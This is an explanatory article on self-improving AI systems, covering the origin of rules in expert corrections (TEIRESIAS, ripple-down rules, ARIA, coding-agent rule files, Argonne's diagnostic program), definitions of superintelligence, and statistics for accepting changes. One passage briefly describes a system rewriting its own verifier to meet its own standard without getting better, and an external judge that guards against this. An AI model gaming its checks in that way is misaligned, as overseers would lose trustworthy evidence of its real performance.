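# Self-improving AI systems that learn from their errors, and whether they lead to superintelligence

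## What is a self-improving AI system, and what is superintelligence?

A self-improving AI system uses the results of its own work to make lasting changes to itself. It may rewrite the instructions it consults, retrain its underlying neural network, or edit the program that proposes the edits. People may approve each change or not be involved at all. Such systems can be useful in themselves, but much of the interest in them comes from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that machines able to design better machines would far surpass human intelligence. An intellect of that kind is called a superintelligence.

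Here is an invented example of the basic process. A company runs an assistant that answers questions about travel expenses. An employee with a noon flight asks whether the company pays for a taxi to the airport, and the assistant says yes. Someone in the finance department reads the exchange and explains that this was a mistake, because the company pays for taxis only when the flight leaves before eight in the morning and no train gets there in time. The system stores this as a rule. A week later, a colleague asks about a taxi for a three o'clock flight from a different airport, and the assistant looks up the rule and says no.

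The system first acts and records what it did. Something must then reveal the error. This error signal is an expert's correction here, but it could also be a failed test or a model's own judgement. The next step is to find the cause. The assistant may never have had the taxi policy, may have had it in a document it did not open, or may have read it and overlooked the departure time. The wrong answer looks the same in all three cases, but adding a rule is the obvious fix only in the first.

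Next, the improver, which may be a person, the system itself or another model, proposes a change. The wording matters, because "never pay for taxis" would also have fixed the answer about the noon flight but would give the wrong answer for a six o'clock flight. A test should catch that kind of mistake. In the test, the revised assistant answers the failed question again, along with some questions it used to get right and, ideally, some held-out tasks, which nobody used to propose or choose the change. A verifier, which may be a person, a program or a model, judges the answers. The system then keeps or rejects the change, goes back to work, and makes new errors. In the taxi case, nobody ran the test, and the change was accepted on the finance department's word.

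### A corrected answer and a lasting change

Suppose the employee had replied that the flight was at noon, and the assistant had apologised and got it right. That would have fixed the answer without improving the system, and the next colleague to ask would get the old mistake. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, call this a task-local correction and contrast it with a persistent change, which alters something that the system retains and that affects later tasks. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, similarly say that a robot is not self-improving when it retries a failed episode. Persistence is a matter of degree, since an update can last for one session, for several, or into the next version of the system (*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, 2026).

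A system can also keep a change without benefiting from it. A stored rule can be wrong, too broad, or correct but never retrieved when it is needed. It can also become outdated, as the taxi rule would if the railway added an earlier train.

Definitions of "self" differ. A strict one would exclude the taxi case, because a human expert supplied the correction. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, require that no human write anything into the robot's models, the software around them or the procedure that improves both. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" to mean only that the process refers back to itself. The looser definition has the advantage of leaving open how much the human contributed, which researchers can then measure.

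### Where a change can be stored

The taxi rule was added to the harness, which consists of the prompts, rules, tools, memory and code around a model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), calls the harness a scaffold and describes changes to it as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model. Anyone can read the taxi rule, and deleting it would bring back the old mistake, because the model itself has learned nothing.

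A change can instead go into the weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. To put the taxi lesson there, an engineer would turn the correction into training examples, perhaps a few hundred questions about taxis with the right answers, and train the model on them. The model then tends to answer correctly without looking up a rule. Ren and colleagues describe this path as slower but more stable, with gains that can spread across many tasks. But nobody can remove a single lesson by deleting a line, and training on taxis may change the model's answers to unrelated questions.

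The remaining place to make a change is the improver's code. If the expenses system keeps drafting rules that are too broad, a change to this code might make it ask the expert for the reason behind every correction, or test each draft against fifty old questions before storing it. This wouldn't immediately change any answers about travel, but it may improve the rules the system drafts later.

Zhou and colleagues put all three places into one formula, which in simpler letters reads:

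$$(W_{\text{new}}, H_{\text{new}}, P_{\text{new}}) = P(W, H, P;\ E)$$

Here $W$ stands for the weights, $H$ for the harness, $P$ for the improvement procedure and $E$ for the store of experience and feedback. The subscript "new" marks what the next round starts from. $P$ appears twice on the right-hand side because it is both the function that makes the changes and one of the things it can change. In most existing systems, the procedure stays the same from round to round, so $P_{\text{new}} = P$. Zhou and colleagues note that the effectiveness of a fixed procedure limits what the system can gain.

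In their scheme, $P$ also contains the verifier. A system that can rewrite its own verifier could learn to satisfy its own standard without getting any better, so they add an external judge consisting of a set of tasks and a scoring rule that the improvement procedure cannot read, train on or modify.

The three places are harder to separate in a running system than in theory. If a single model both answers the questions and drafts the rules, training its weights changes the worker and the improver at once. But getting better at one role need not make the model better at the other. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that the current best agent is not necessarily the one most capable of producing stronger descendants.

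### What counts as superintelligence

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, a definition that closely follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's. It excludes systems that are only slightly better than the best experts, as well as chess programs that beat every human player but can do nothing else.

Other writers define superintelligence differently. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* defines it as a system that exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains, but doesn't specify by how much. Cunningham (2026), *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes two much more demanding definitions. The scenario *AI 2027* requires a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task, and the philosopher David Chalmers requires one at least as far beyond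 the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A system could meet the magazine's definition and still fall far short of Chalmers's, so a forecast that superintelligence is close means little unless readers know which definition the forecaster is using.

*AI 2027* also names some stages on the way to superintelligence. One is the "superhuman AI researcher", which does the job of the best human AI researcher, only faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies. Such a system might be hopeless at surgery or diplomacy, and so fall short of superintelligence, but it would still have the skill that self-improvement requires.

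None of these definitions depends on how the system came about. Human engineers could in principle build a superintelligence that never changed itself, and the expenses assistant could improve itself for years without becoming superintelligent.

### Why "recursive self-improvement" has no agreed meaning

In programming, a recursive function takes its own output as an input. Jonathan Zittrain, a legal scholar and computer scientist, applies this idea to AI in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026). In his example, somebody asks an AI to create a better AI, then asks the new AI to do the same, and so on. Definitions of recursive self-improvement agree that the improved system becomes better at making further improvements. They differ on how much people may help and how fast the improvement must happen.

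Two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sorted the competing uses of the term in a note on the economics of self-improvement. The weakest definition covers any feedback from better AI to the making of better AI, and they list the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk among those who use it. *From AGI to ASI* also uses it, defining the process as AI facilitating its own research and development. AI already meets this standard. The computer scientist John Thickstun observes in Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

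A second group reserves the term for full autonomy. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic use it for a system that can design and develop its own successor without people. Clark has elsewhere called this the "maximalist" version and also described a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories work faster and the speed-ups compound. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that recursive improvement can involve AI agents, humans, automated evaluators and computers working together, without any program rewriting itself. It calls the process "autonomous recursive self-improvement" only when AI systems do much of the work with limited human direction.

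The third criterion is acceleration. METR's researchers cite the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's view that the feedback must be strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, meaning growth whose percentage rate keeps rising.

Autonomy and acceleration are easily confused, but neither implies the other. A laboratory with no humans could make less progress each year because the remaining ideas are harder to find, while one full of people could speed up because its AI tools improve faster than the ideas get harder. Two observers could agree on every fact about a company and still disagree over whether recursive self-improvement has begun there, if one uses the term to mean autonomy and the other acceleration. For this reason, METR's researchers decided not to use the term in a technical sense. They ask whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", which is roughly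 progress that keeps speeding up without growing inputs of human labour or computing power from outside.

Engineers who build agents also use the term in a more modest sense. Bai and colleagues apply it to a loop in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a robot's skill, while the model and its method of diagnosing failures stay fixed. They state that the recursion applies to the skill, not to the model that writes it.

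### A scale of five levels

One attempt to bring order came in September 2026 from Duan and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Their paper, *The Last AI Built by Humans*, ranks systems by how much of the work of improvement the AI controls. The descriptions in CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* and in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) together give this ladder:

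1. Execution: the AI carries out improvement procedures that human engineers designed.
2. Strategy: it chooses how to upgrade itself.
3. Experience: it determines what new information or experience it needs.
4. Deployment: it adapts to changes after release.
5. Inherited mechanisms: it makes lasting refinements to the methods of improvement themselves, and its successors take them over.

The expenses assistant would reach the first rung at most. Bai and colleagues place their robot system on the first three rungs and do not claim that it reaches the fifth.

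The top level, level 5, has a weak form called "structural" and a strong form called "effective". *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) summarizes the difference. A system reaches structural level 5 when it changes its improvement mechanism and later rounds inherit and reuse the change. It reaches effective level 5 only when its successors turn out better under comparable budgets and independent assessment. A program that kept rewriting its own improver without getting any better could therefore satisfy the structural condition.

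Any ladder of autonomy has this limit, because it ranks systems by who is in charge of the changes and doesn't measure what the changes achieve or how quickly. The same level number can also mean different things on different scales. On Zhou and colleagues' scale for robots, which runs from L0 to L5, L3 means that the system improves across several tasks under a fixed procedure, while Level 3 on Duan and colleagues' scale concerns the choice of experience.

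### A better product, a better improver, an accelerating process

Suppose the expenses assistant has stored four hundred rules after a year and now gets far more answers right. The company has a better product if the test questions were held-out tasks and the grader did not share the blind spots of whoever chose the rules. Chen and colleagues separate claims that a product has improved from claims about the process of improvement, and they stress that many useful systems get all their gains from an improver that never changes.

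The system may have improved without becoming better at improving. The four-hundredth rule may have taken the finance department as much effort as the first and be just as clumsy, in which case the gains come only from accumulating rules. One can check this with what Chen and colleagues call a swap test, which gives the early and late improvers the same starting assistant and the same budget, then compares the resulting assistants. A high score for the final assistant can't replace this comparison, because by then both the improver and the assistant it works on have changed.

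An improver can keep getting better without accelerating progress. If each revision makes it better by half as much as the revision before (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, and so on), it levels off about 21 per cent above where it began. To support a claim that improvements compound, Chen and colleagues therefore ask for repeated swap tests in which the improver's gains grow from one test to the next, with the total cost reported.

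## How does an expert's correction become a stored rule?

In the travel-expenses example, one sentence from the finance department became a rule straight away. Real corrections are rarely so easy to turn into rules, because an expert can see that an answer is wrong without knowing which piece of knowledge the program lacked. Researchers met this problem in the 1970s while building expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from many hand-written rules. The knowledge came from specialists who often couldn't program, so a programmer had to sit with them and turn what they knew into rules.

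### Tracing a wrong conclusion to a missing rule

MYCIN, a medical expert system, identified the bacteria causing an infection and recommended antibiotics. Each of its rules had conditions, a conclusion and a number for the strength of the evidence. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program that took over much of the programmer's work in correcting MYCIN.

Davis records a session in which MYCIN had attributed a patient's bloodstream infection to *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert replied that *Pseudomonas* was wrong and that two other bacteria were missing. TEIRESIAS began with the wrong entry and displayed the rule behind it, Rule 184, which treats *Pseudomonas* as a weak possibility (0.3) when the bacterium has a certain shape, stain and oxygen requirement and its category is unknown.

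The expert thought the rule was fine, but said that MYCIN should have been able to work out the category, which was Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. TEIRESIAS then listed two rules that might have led to this category, along with the condition on which each had failed. One of them covered only infections caught in hospital. The expert confirmed that both rules were correct and that neither should have applied here, so the explanation was a missing rule. Weakening Rule 184 because it had produced the wrong answer would have damaged a good rule.

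So the expert typed a new rule, Rule 383: if the infection is a primary bacteraemia (one in the bloodstream with no known source elsewhere) and the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, there is strong evidence (0.8) for Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS turned this into code and back into English for approval, and the expert had to correct the first translation. The program also compared the draft with a statistical profile of the existing rules about categories. Rules that mentioned the infection and the sample site usually also mentioned where the organism had entered the body, so TEIRESIAS proposed a third condition and filled in "the digestive tract" from the patient's record. The expert accepted it. Davis points out that such a guess fits the rule to the present patient, although the right condition may be more general.

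TEIRESIAS stored the rule with its author, the date, the patient and the expert's reason for adding it. Then it reran the consultation, and all three errors were gone. Once MYCIN could establish the category, Rule 184 no longer applied, and another rule used the category to infer the two missing bacteria. But Davis had created the fault by deleting a rule from a working system, so it was no surprise that one rule could repair it. He thought the method was best suited to the later stages of development, when a program may lack only a rule or two.

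TEIRESIAS recomputed the statistical profile after every change, so each new rule could improve the suggestions for the next one. That would be a small case of a system getting better at improving, but Davis says only that it may happen and doesn't measure it. The suggestions could also get worse, because a profile built from mistaken rules would steer experts towards similar mistakes.

### Why an exception is safer than an edit

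Rerunning one patient's consultation shows whether a new rule fixes that patient's diagnosis, but not how the rule affects other patients' diagnoses. Davis left that problem largely unsolved.

The maintainers of Garvan ES-1, a program in Sydney that interpreted thyroid tests, faced this problem every day. The program had been in routine use since 1984 and had grown to about 650 rules for sixty diagnoses. The rules interacted so much that the maintainers could add only about two a day. Paul Compton and R. Jansen responded with a method called ripple-down rules. Gaines and Compton report in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* that a rebuilt version needed about 550 simpler rules, and that experts could add ten an hour.

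The expert leaves the faulty rule as it is and attaches an exception to it. Each rule can link to two others. The program tries one next if the original rule's conditions hold and the other if they don't. The last rule whose conditions hold supplies the diagnosis. With each rule, the system also stores the case that prompted it, called a cornerstone case.

Gaines and Compton give an example with numbered diagnoses. A patient with low readings on two measures of thyroid hormone, T3 and FTI, gets diagnosis 32. If TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, is also high, an exception to this rule changes the diagnosis to 11. The exception came from the case of patient 25, the only patient it has applied to so far.

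Now patient 41 arrives with low T3, low FTI and high TSH. The program gives diagnosis 11, but the expert says it should be 15, so the system shows the expert patients 41 and 25 side by side. Gaines and Compton list three relevant differences: whether the patient is sick, an entry labelled "ovulatory", and a second TSH reading. The expert chooses the first. The system then adds an exception to the exception, so that a patient who reaches the rule for diagnosis 11 and is also sick gets diagnosis 15.

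Suppose the expert had instead written a general rule, checked before all the others, that every sick patient has diagnosis 15. That rule would also have corrected patient 41's diagnosis. But patient 2, the cornerstone case for diagnosis 32, was sick too, so the rule would have wrongly changed that patient's diagnosis to 15.

| Patient | T3 and FTI | TSH | Sick | Correct diagnosis | With the local exception | With the general rule |
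|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | low | normal | yes | 32 | 32 | **15** |
| 25 | low | high | no | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 41 | low | high | yes | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The local exception applies only to people with high TSH, so patient 2 never reaches it. Editing the rule for diagnosis 11 would also be awkward. If the expert added "and the patient is not sick" to its conditions, patient 41 would fall back to the rule above and get diagnosis 32, which is wrong too. Gaines and Compton note that, in general, editing a rule requires considering the cases under both that rule and its parent, while adding an exception requires considering only one rule's cases.

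The protection is incomplete. Compton, Preston and colleagues say in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* that the method preserves earlier performance at least for the stored cases. Suppose a sick patient had correctly received diagnosis 11 last year, but nobody had stored the case. The new exception would change that diagnosis without warning. An exception limits where such errors can occur, but finding them requires a check against past cases.

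In a later version, which can give several diagnoses at once, a new rule may apply to many stored cases. In *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, by Kang, Preston and Compton, the system shows the expert one stored case that the draft rule would wrongly cover, and the expert narrows the rule by picking a condition that excludes that case. The system then rules out any other cases the condition excludes and shows one of those that remain. Compton and colleagues found that experts usually had a precise enough rule after seeing two or three cases.

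Adding rules this way took little enough time to fit into daily work. At St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney, a trainee pathologist built up a system called PEIRS to about 2,000 rules, adding all but 200 of them while it was already writing comments on laboratory reports. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, it ran from 1991 to 1995 and stopped only because the hospital's new computer system couldn't connect to it. A commercial successor reached 3,000 rules over eight years. Its experts spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about ten hours or less in later years. These figures don't measure how accurate the comments were. Compton owns a small share of the company that sells the software.

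### Knowing when to ask

All of this depends on somebody noticing the error. Checking every output is laborious, so Compton and colleagues tried having the program warn the expert about unusual cases. For each sequence of rules, the program recorded the values it had seen and gave a warning when a new patient had a value outside that record. In an early trial, the researchers rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system, and the program warned about every error but also gave needless warnings in about 40 per cent of cases. In larger tests with simulated experts, the warnings caught many of the errors but not all.

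A recent system called ARIA uses a language model for the same purpose. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of ARIA on TikTok Pay, a payment service that must check whether new customers appear on lists of sanctioned or otherwise risky people. ARIA receives a customer's details and a similar entry from a list, and decides whether they describe the same person.

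In one of the paper's fictional examples, the customer is Li Xiaoming and the list contains a Li Xiao Ming with the same date of birth but no nationality. ARIA first answers that they match. It then works through a fixed set of questions about its evidence, its assumptions, its knowledge of the policy and similar past cases. It has a rule about spaces in names but none about missing nationalities, so it rates its confidence as moderate. When its confidence is moderate or low, ARIA asks an expert if it hasn't used up its allowance of questions. Here it asks for the right answer and for the rule on missing nationalities.

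ARIA stores the reply with an identifier, the date it arrived, the date somebody last confirmed it, and a status: valid, potentially outdated or superseded. When a new case comes in, it ranks the stored items by

$$\text{score} = w \times e^{-\lambda (t - t_v)} \times r$$

where $w$ depends on the status (1 for a valid item, 0 for a superseded one), $t - t_v$ is the time since the last confirmation, $\lambda$ sets how fast old items fade, and $r$ measures how relevant the item is to the case. The formula treats age as a sign of staleness, which is only sometimes right. If $\lambda$ made scores halve every ninety days, a correct rule that nobody had confirmed for a year would keep about 6 per cent of its original score.

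ARIA also checks every new item for conflicts with existing ones. In another example, it has a rule from April 2025 that Chinese names must match exactly in their romanised spelling. In May, an expert says that small variations such as "Zhang" and "Zang" are acceptable if other details match closely, and that an exact match is no longer required. ARIA finds the old rule because it covers the same subject, and a language model compares the two and marks the old one as superseded. If the expert instead allowed variations only for common names with identical birth dates, it would be unclear whether this replaced the old rule or was an exception to it, so ARIA would ask.

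For the test, He and colleagues ran 11,846 real cases in the order they occurred, and TikTok's compliance experts answered the questions. Only 156 cases were true matches. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report for ARIA with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The first row shows GPT-4o without ARIA.

| Questions allowed | True matches found (of 156) | False alarms (of 11,690) |
|---|---|---|
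| none | 110 | about 4,050 |
| 50 | 125 | about 3,330 |
| 100 | 130 | about 3,010 |
| 500 | 135 | about 2,560 |
| 1,000 | 139 | about 2,310 |
| no limit (3,121 used) | 147 | about 1,390 |

ARIA improved at its task, and the experts' first answers helped most. The first 50 answers helped it find 15 more matches, and the next 950 added 14. Even with 1,000 answers, about 94% of the matches ARIA reported were false, and a match usually prevents the customer from opening an account.

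ARIA's advantage over simpler ways of using the same experts was modest. With 1,000 questions, ARIA found 139 matches. A baseline that asked an expert whenever the model's confidence was low found 136, but raised about 200 more false alarms. A model that used a fixed store, filled beforehand with an equivalent amount of expert knowledge, found 130. Reflexion, in which the system writes lessons for itself, found 120 without any expert. The gap was larger for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which found 131 matches with ARIA and 109 after training on an equivalent set of expert answers.

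He and colleagues also tested ARIA on CUAD, a public collection of contracts, by having it sort 13,101 clauses into 41 types. GPT-4o alone was 49 per cent accurate. ARIA reached 64 per cent with 2,000 questions, compared with 58 per cent for the low-confidence baseline. The "expert" in this experiment was another language model, so the result indicates that ARIA can learn from a better-informed source, but it is weaker evidence about learning from people, who can be late, inconsistent or wrong.

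### Does a growing rule file catch more and more errors?

Programmers who work with coding agents already have a supply of corrections, because colleagues review each other's code and leave written comments. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) describes how a team turned such comments into rules. The engineer who receives a comment asks whether the same mistake could plausibly happen again in a different context. If so, the engineer adds a rule to a shared text file, which every agent reads at the start of each session. The agent also goes through a checklist based on the rules before it submits code.

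Rule 17, for instance, applies whenever an agent sets up a new internal connection for sending web requests. The agent must add the connection to a list of permitted ones, or the program will fail a security check when it runs. The entry also records the date, the matching checklist item and the review comment that led to the rule. TEIRESIAS attached much the same information to Rule 383, but without a scope.

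Aggarwal and Ghalaty claim a ratchet effect, in which the set of errors that the agent can detect only grows. The rule file grew from 5 behavioural rules to 10 after one week, 16 after two and 18 after three, then stayed at 18 in the fourth week. Only 7 of the 18 came from human reviewers. Of the rest, 4 came from automated review tools, 4 from the agents' own analysis and 3 from failures in running software.

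As evidence that the rules worked, Aggarwal and Ghalaty report no repeats of nine types of error in 74 "session-exposures". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an exposure is any session after a rule was added, whether or not the agent had an opportunity to make the mistake. A rule added in the third of the eleven sessions, for example, counts as having eight exposures. Only four of the eleven sessions consisted mainly of writing code. The paper also acknowledges that there was no comparison group without the rules, so nobody knows how many repeats there would have been without them.

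The team's experience also counts against the ratchet. Rule 1 required code to close every object of a certain kind after using it, but Rule 8 prohibited closing one such object, a web connection that a shared component creates and manages. An agent that obeyed Rule 1 would have made the mistake Rule 8 was meant to prevent. A reviewer spotted the contradiction, and the team narrowed Rule 1. The team's procedure also lets engineers rewrite rules and merge overlapping ones, and a careless rewrite could bring back an old error.

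The team's record of past mistakes does grow. Whether the agent detects more of them depends on whether it follows every rule as the list gets longer. The file was still short, at about 6,250 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which is less than 5 per cent of what a model with a 128,000-token limit can read at once. To test the ratchet, the team would have to give the agent all the old error-prone tasks again after each change.

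Ripple-down rules come closer to a ratchet because the program's structure determines which rule applies. ARIA and the coding agents keep their rules as ordinary text, which is quicker to write and can express almost anything, but a language model has to decide what each rule covers every time it reads it. The two approaches can also work together. *Paul Compton's home page* describes systems in which ripple-down rules sit around another program, possibly a machine-learned one, and override its answer only in cases an expert has corrected.

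### Why the reason matters more than the right answer

The correct diagnosis for patient 41 was 15, but the system could not have worked out how to diagnose the next patient from that alone. Patient 41 differed from patient 25 in three ways, and a rule based on any one of them would have diagnosed both patients correctly. The expert chose sickness, and that choice determined which other patients would get diagnosis 15.

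He and colleagues tested a version of ARIA that could ask experts only for the correct answer, not for rules or explanations. With 100 questions, it found 124 matches instead of 130 and raised about 330 more false alarms. The restriction removed several kinds of help at once, so the result doesn't isolate the value of a reason. Chance may also explain part of the six-match difference. Switching off conflict handling did about as much harm, with 125 matches and about 345 more false alarms.

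Recording the reason for a rule also makes the rule easier to repair later. The coding team could resolve the conflict between its two rules by checking whether the shared component closes its own connections. Without the reason for Rule 8, they would have had two contradictory instructions and no way to choose between them. TEIRESIAS required a written explanation because MYCIN's experts had sometimes come across old rules that seemed to make little sense and wondered why anyone had added them.

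Yet an expert's reason may be a defence of the answer rather than an account of how the expert reached it. Kang and colleagues say that the experts they observed never explained how they had arrived at a judgement. Instead, the experts argued that it was correct, and their arguments varied with the context. A pathologist who compares patient 41 with patient 25 mentions sickness, but might mention something else after seeing a different patient. This is a good argument for keeping the rule narrow and storing the case with it, so that a later expert can see which comparison the first one was making.

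### Where corrections run out

Every system described here depends on people who have time to answer and are usually right. A wrong correction can do more harm than a wrong answer, because the system applies the correction again and again. Good corrections may also become scarcer as the system improves. The ARIA paper (He et al.) warns that experts who rely on ARIA could gradually lose the skills they need to correct it.

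Outdated rules are hard to find until someone notices a bad answer. ARIA can mark a rule as superseded when an expert supplies a newer one, but if a policy changes and nobody mentions it, ARIA keeps treating the old rule as valid. Cornerstone cases can make the problem worse. If the travel company started paying for taxis to noon flights, a stored case with the old answer would count against the new rule until someone updated the case.

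Some knowledge is difficult to put into rules. Davis doubted that his approach would suit tasks such as recognising speech or the objects in a scene, because people cannot describe much of how they do them. In medicine, the relevant fact may be missing from the record. Gaines and Compton consider a new patient who matches an earlier one in every recorded detail but needs a different diagnosis. No rule based on those details can distinguish the two. An expert can sometimes think of another detail to record that does, but a program that learns only from a database's existing columns cannot.

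## How do experts decide which changes to keep?

Aggarwal and Ghalaty's coding team kept its rules but did not compare the agent's work with and without them. A stricter procedure is to test each change against experts' answers and keep it only if it helps. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes such a procedure for a chatbot that answers questions from users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. A separate program analyzes the chatbot's logs to identify why answers went wrong. The experts' corrections serve mainly to improve this diagnostic program.

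### Finding the cause of a bad answer

Suppose a user asks a documentation chatbot how to run an AI coding assistant on one of the machines and gets a useless answer. The documentation may not cover coding assistants, in which case a writer has to add the information. If it does cover them, the chatbot's search may have failed to return the right page, which a search engineer has to fix. Or the chatbot may have had the page and misread it, which is a problem for whoever runs the model.

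The diagnostic program goes through an ordered list of 28 rules and applies the first one whose conditions hold. It can attribute a failure to missing knowledge, retrieval (the search for relevant passages), the chatbot's instructions, the model or an outside tool. It can also report that nothing went wrong or that the cause is unknown. Rules about outages and broken tools come first, because an answer given during an outage doesn't show the model's ability. Simple checks come next, such as whether the answer describes another facility's computers.

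The program next checks whether the passages the chatbot received were enough to answer the question, and whether the necessary information exists anywhere in the document collection. If the passages were enough, the program examines the answer itself. If they weren't, but the information exists, retrieval failed. If the information isn't in the collection, somebody has to write a page that provides it.

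Rules about answer quality come after this test because poor retrieval usually makes the answer poor too. If they came earlier, the search engine's faults would count against the model. For the same reason, the test never uses the chatbot's answer. The program searches the whole collection by rewording the question, splitting it into requirements and checking each essential one.

This distinction affects many repairs. In a set of real user questions, 76 per cent of the facts missing from the retrieved passages were already in the collection, so adding new pages would not have been the right fix. The collection did lack information about coding assistants. The search found nothing about five named tools, so the team wrote a page on the subject. When the researchers gave this page directly to the chatbot, its use of the relevant facts rose from 7.0 to 20.2 per cent, compared with 6.0 per cent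 when they gave it an unrelated page of the same length. The page could contribute at most this much, because in normal use the search would have to find it first.

### One change, from correction to verdict

The team needed diagnoses it could trust to judge changes to the diagnostic program. Three scientists labelled exchanges from 150 chatbot sessions, and a fourth resolved disagreements. This produced 150 labelled cases, though about two thirds had a label from only one expert. The team used 98 cases for training and held out 52, keeping all exchanges from one session in the same set.

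An expert who rejects a diagnosis enters the correct cause and a written reason. In the coding-assistant example, the expert might change "model" to "retrieval" and explain that the relevant page uses the product's old name.

The first accepted change let a language model that acts as a second judge overrule the rule list, but only after seven kinds of rule. At the start, its disagreements with the list had no effect. The team proposed the change because the experts' labels showed that the model was most useful when the list had reached a diagnosis from missing or weak evidence, since the model could search the documents for more.

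Before a trial, a reviewer names the cases that should change and some control cases that should not. The team accepts the change only if the targets improve and the controls stay stable. This change corrected nine diagnoses and made no correct ones wrong. An earlier comparison on 45 evaluation cases found no difference in accuracy between giving the judge this limited authority and letting it decide everything. Jiang and colleagues preferred the limit because people can inspect the seven conditions and predict what the program will do.

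The team ran 16 trials. It accepted 3 changes and rejected 9, and the other 4 were reference runs. Most of the rejected changes were meant to alter the judge's conclusion without giving it new evidence. The table shows how many diagnoses agreed with the experts after each accepted change.

| Version of the diagnostic program | Training cases (98) | Held-out cases (52) | All cases (150) |
|---|---|---|---|
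| Starting version | 73 | 35 | 108 |
| Judge can overrule seven kinds of rule | 80 | 37 | 117 |
| Revised checks on passages and clarifying questions | 81 | 39 | 120 |
| Stricter rules on clarifying questions | 83 | 40 | 123 |

The team also ran the program on all 2,174 logged exchanges. The share left unexplained fell from 41.4 to 14.2 per cent. Most of the drop came from the 729 exchanges for which the retrieval test had previously returned no verdict. The new version classed 198 of the exchanges that had lacked a retrieval verdict and been left unexplained as not failures. Fewer unexplained cases don't imply more correct diagnoses, and the experts had labelled only 150 cases.

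### What a meaningless edit can do

One of the reference runs was a null control, in which the team edited a prompt without changing its meaning. The program had stored the model's replies to the old wording, so the edit made the model answer again. In one run, 9 of 171 diagnoses changed, and in a repeat, 11 did. Only two cases changed both times, so the team couldn't eliminate this variation by removing a few unstable cases.

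The second and third accepted changes each raised agreement by three cases. That is weak evidence by itself, because a meaningless edit altered three times as many diagnoses, though some of those alterations would cancel out in the total.

Naming the targets in advance makes the evidence stronger. If about 6 per cent of diagnoses change by chance, independently of each other, the probability that four named cases all change is $0.06^4$, or about 1 in 77,000. The real probability is higher, because some cases are less stable than others. A reviewer who instead chose the four cases after seeing the results could find apparent successes in almost any run.

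This instability also appears outside Argonne. *WatchPoint* (2026) compares two runs of a coding model that were equivalent up to the end of the first attempt. Of 980 web-programming tasks, 113 passed in one run and failed in the other. Both runs used temperature zero, a setting meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible.

A null control also corrects for the way people choose problems. They tend to pick a problem when it looks especially bad, and part of that is bad luck that will not recur. The Argonne chatbot asked too many clarifying questions, so the team tried a new instruction on 288 questions. With one model, the number of clarifying questions fell from 145 to 101. But a rerun without the new instruction produced 128, so 17 of the 44-question drop happened without it. With the instruction, the chatbot also failed more often to ask for missing information when it should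 have, in 9 cases compared with 4 in the null run.

### How much can five extra cases establish?

Agreement on the held-out cases rose from 35 to 40 of 52. The strength of this evidence depends on how many cases changed in each direction. The new version could have corrected five diagnoses and made no new errors, or corrected ten and made five new errors. Cases that both versions got right, or both got wrong, don't favour either version.

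If a change makes no real difference, each case that switches is like a coin toss. The probability of getting at least $w$ wins among $m$ switches is

$$p = \sum_{k=w}^{m} \binom{m}{k} \frac{1}{2^m}$$

A net gain of five wins is weaker evidence when it includes more losses. The probability of doing at least as well by chance is 3.1 per cent for five wins and no losses, 9.0 per cent for seven wins and two losses, and 15.1 per cent for ten wins and five losses. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) contrasts five wins and three losses, which is unconvincing (36 per cent), with eight wins and no losses, which is convincing (0.4 per cent). A larger net gain also strengthens the evidence. *Measure First, Then Allocate* (Tran, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that twelve wins and four losses meet the customary 5 per cent standard, while four wins and no losses just miss it.

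The Argonne result is, at best, moderately good evidence of some improvement. Rerun noise at the null control's rate would switch only about three of the 52 diagnoses, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The size of the improvement is much less certain, with a rough 95 per cent interval of 2 to 18 percentage points even with no losses.

Losses also matter because users may already rely on the answers that a change breaks. Wang and colleagues tested a common rule that keeps any edit that raises the average score. With one model on a set of office-document questions, edits accepted under this rule broke 42.8 per cent of the items the system had previously solved. Their alternative can count one loss as heavily as several wins and can limit losses.

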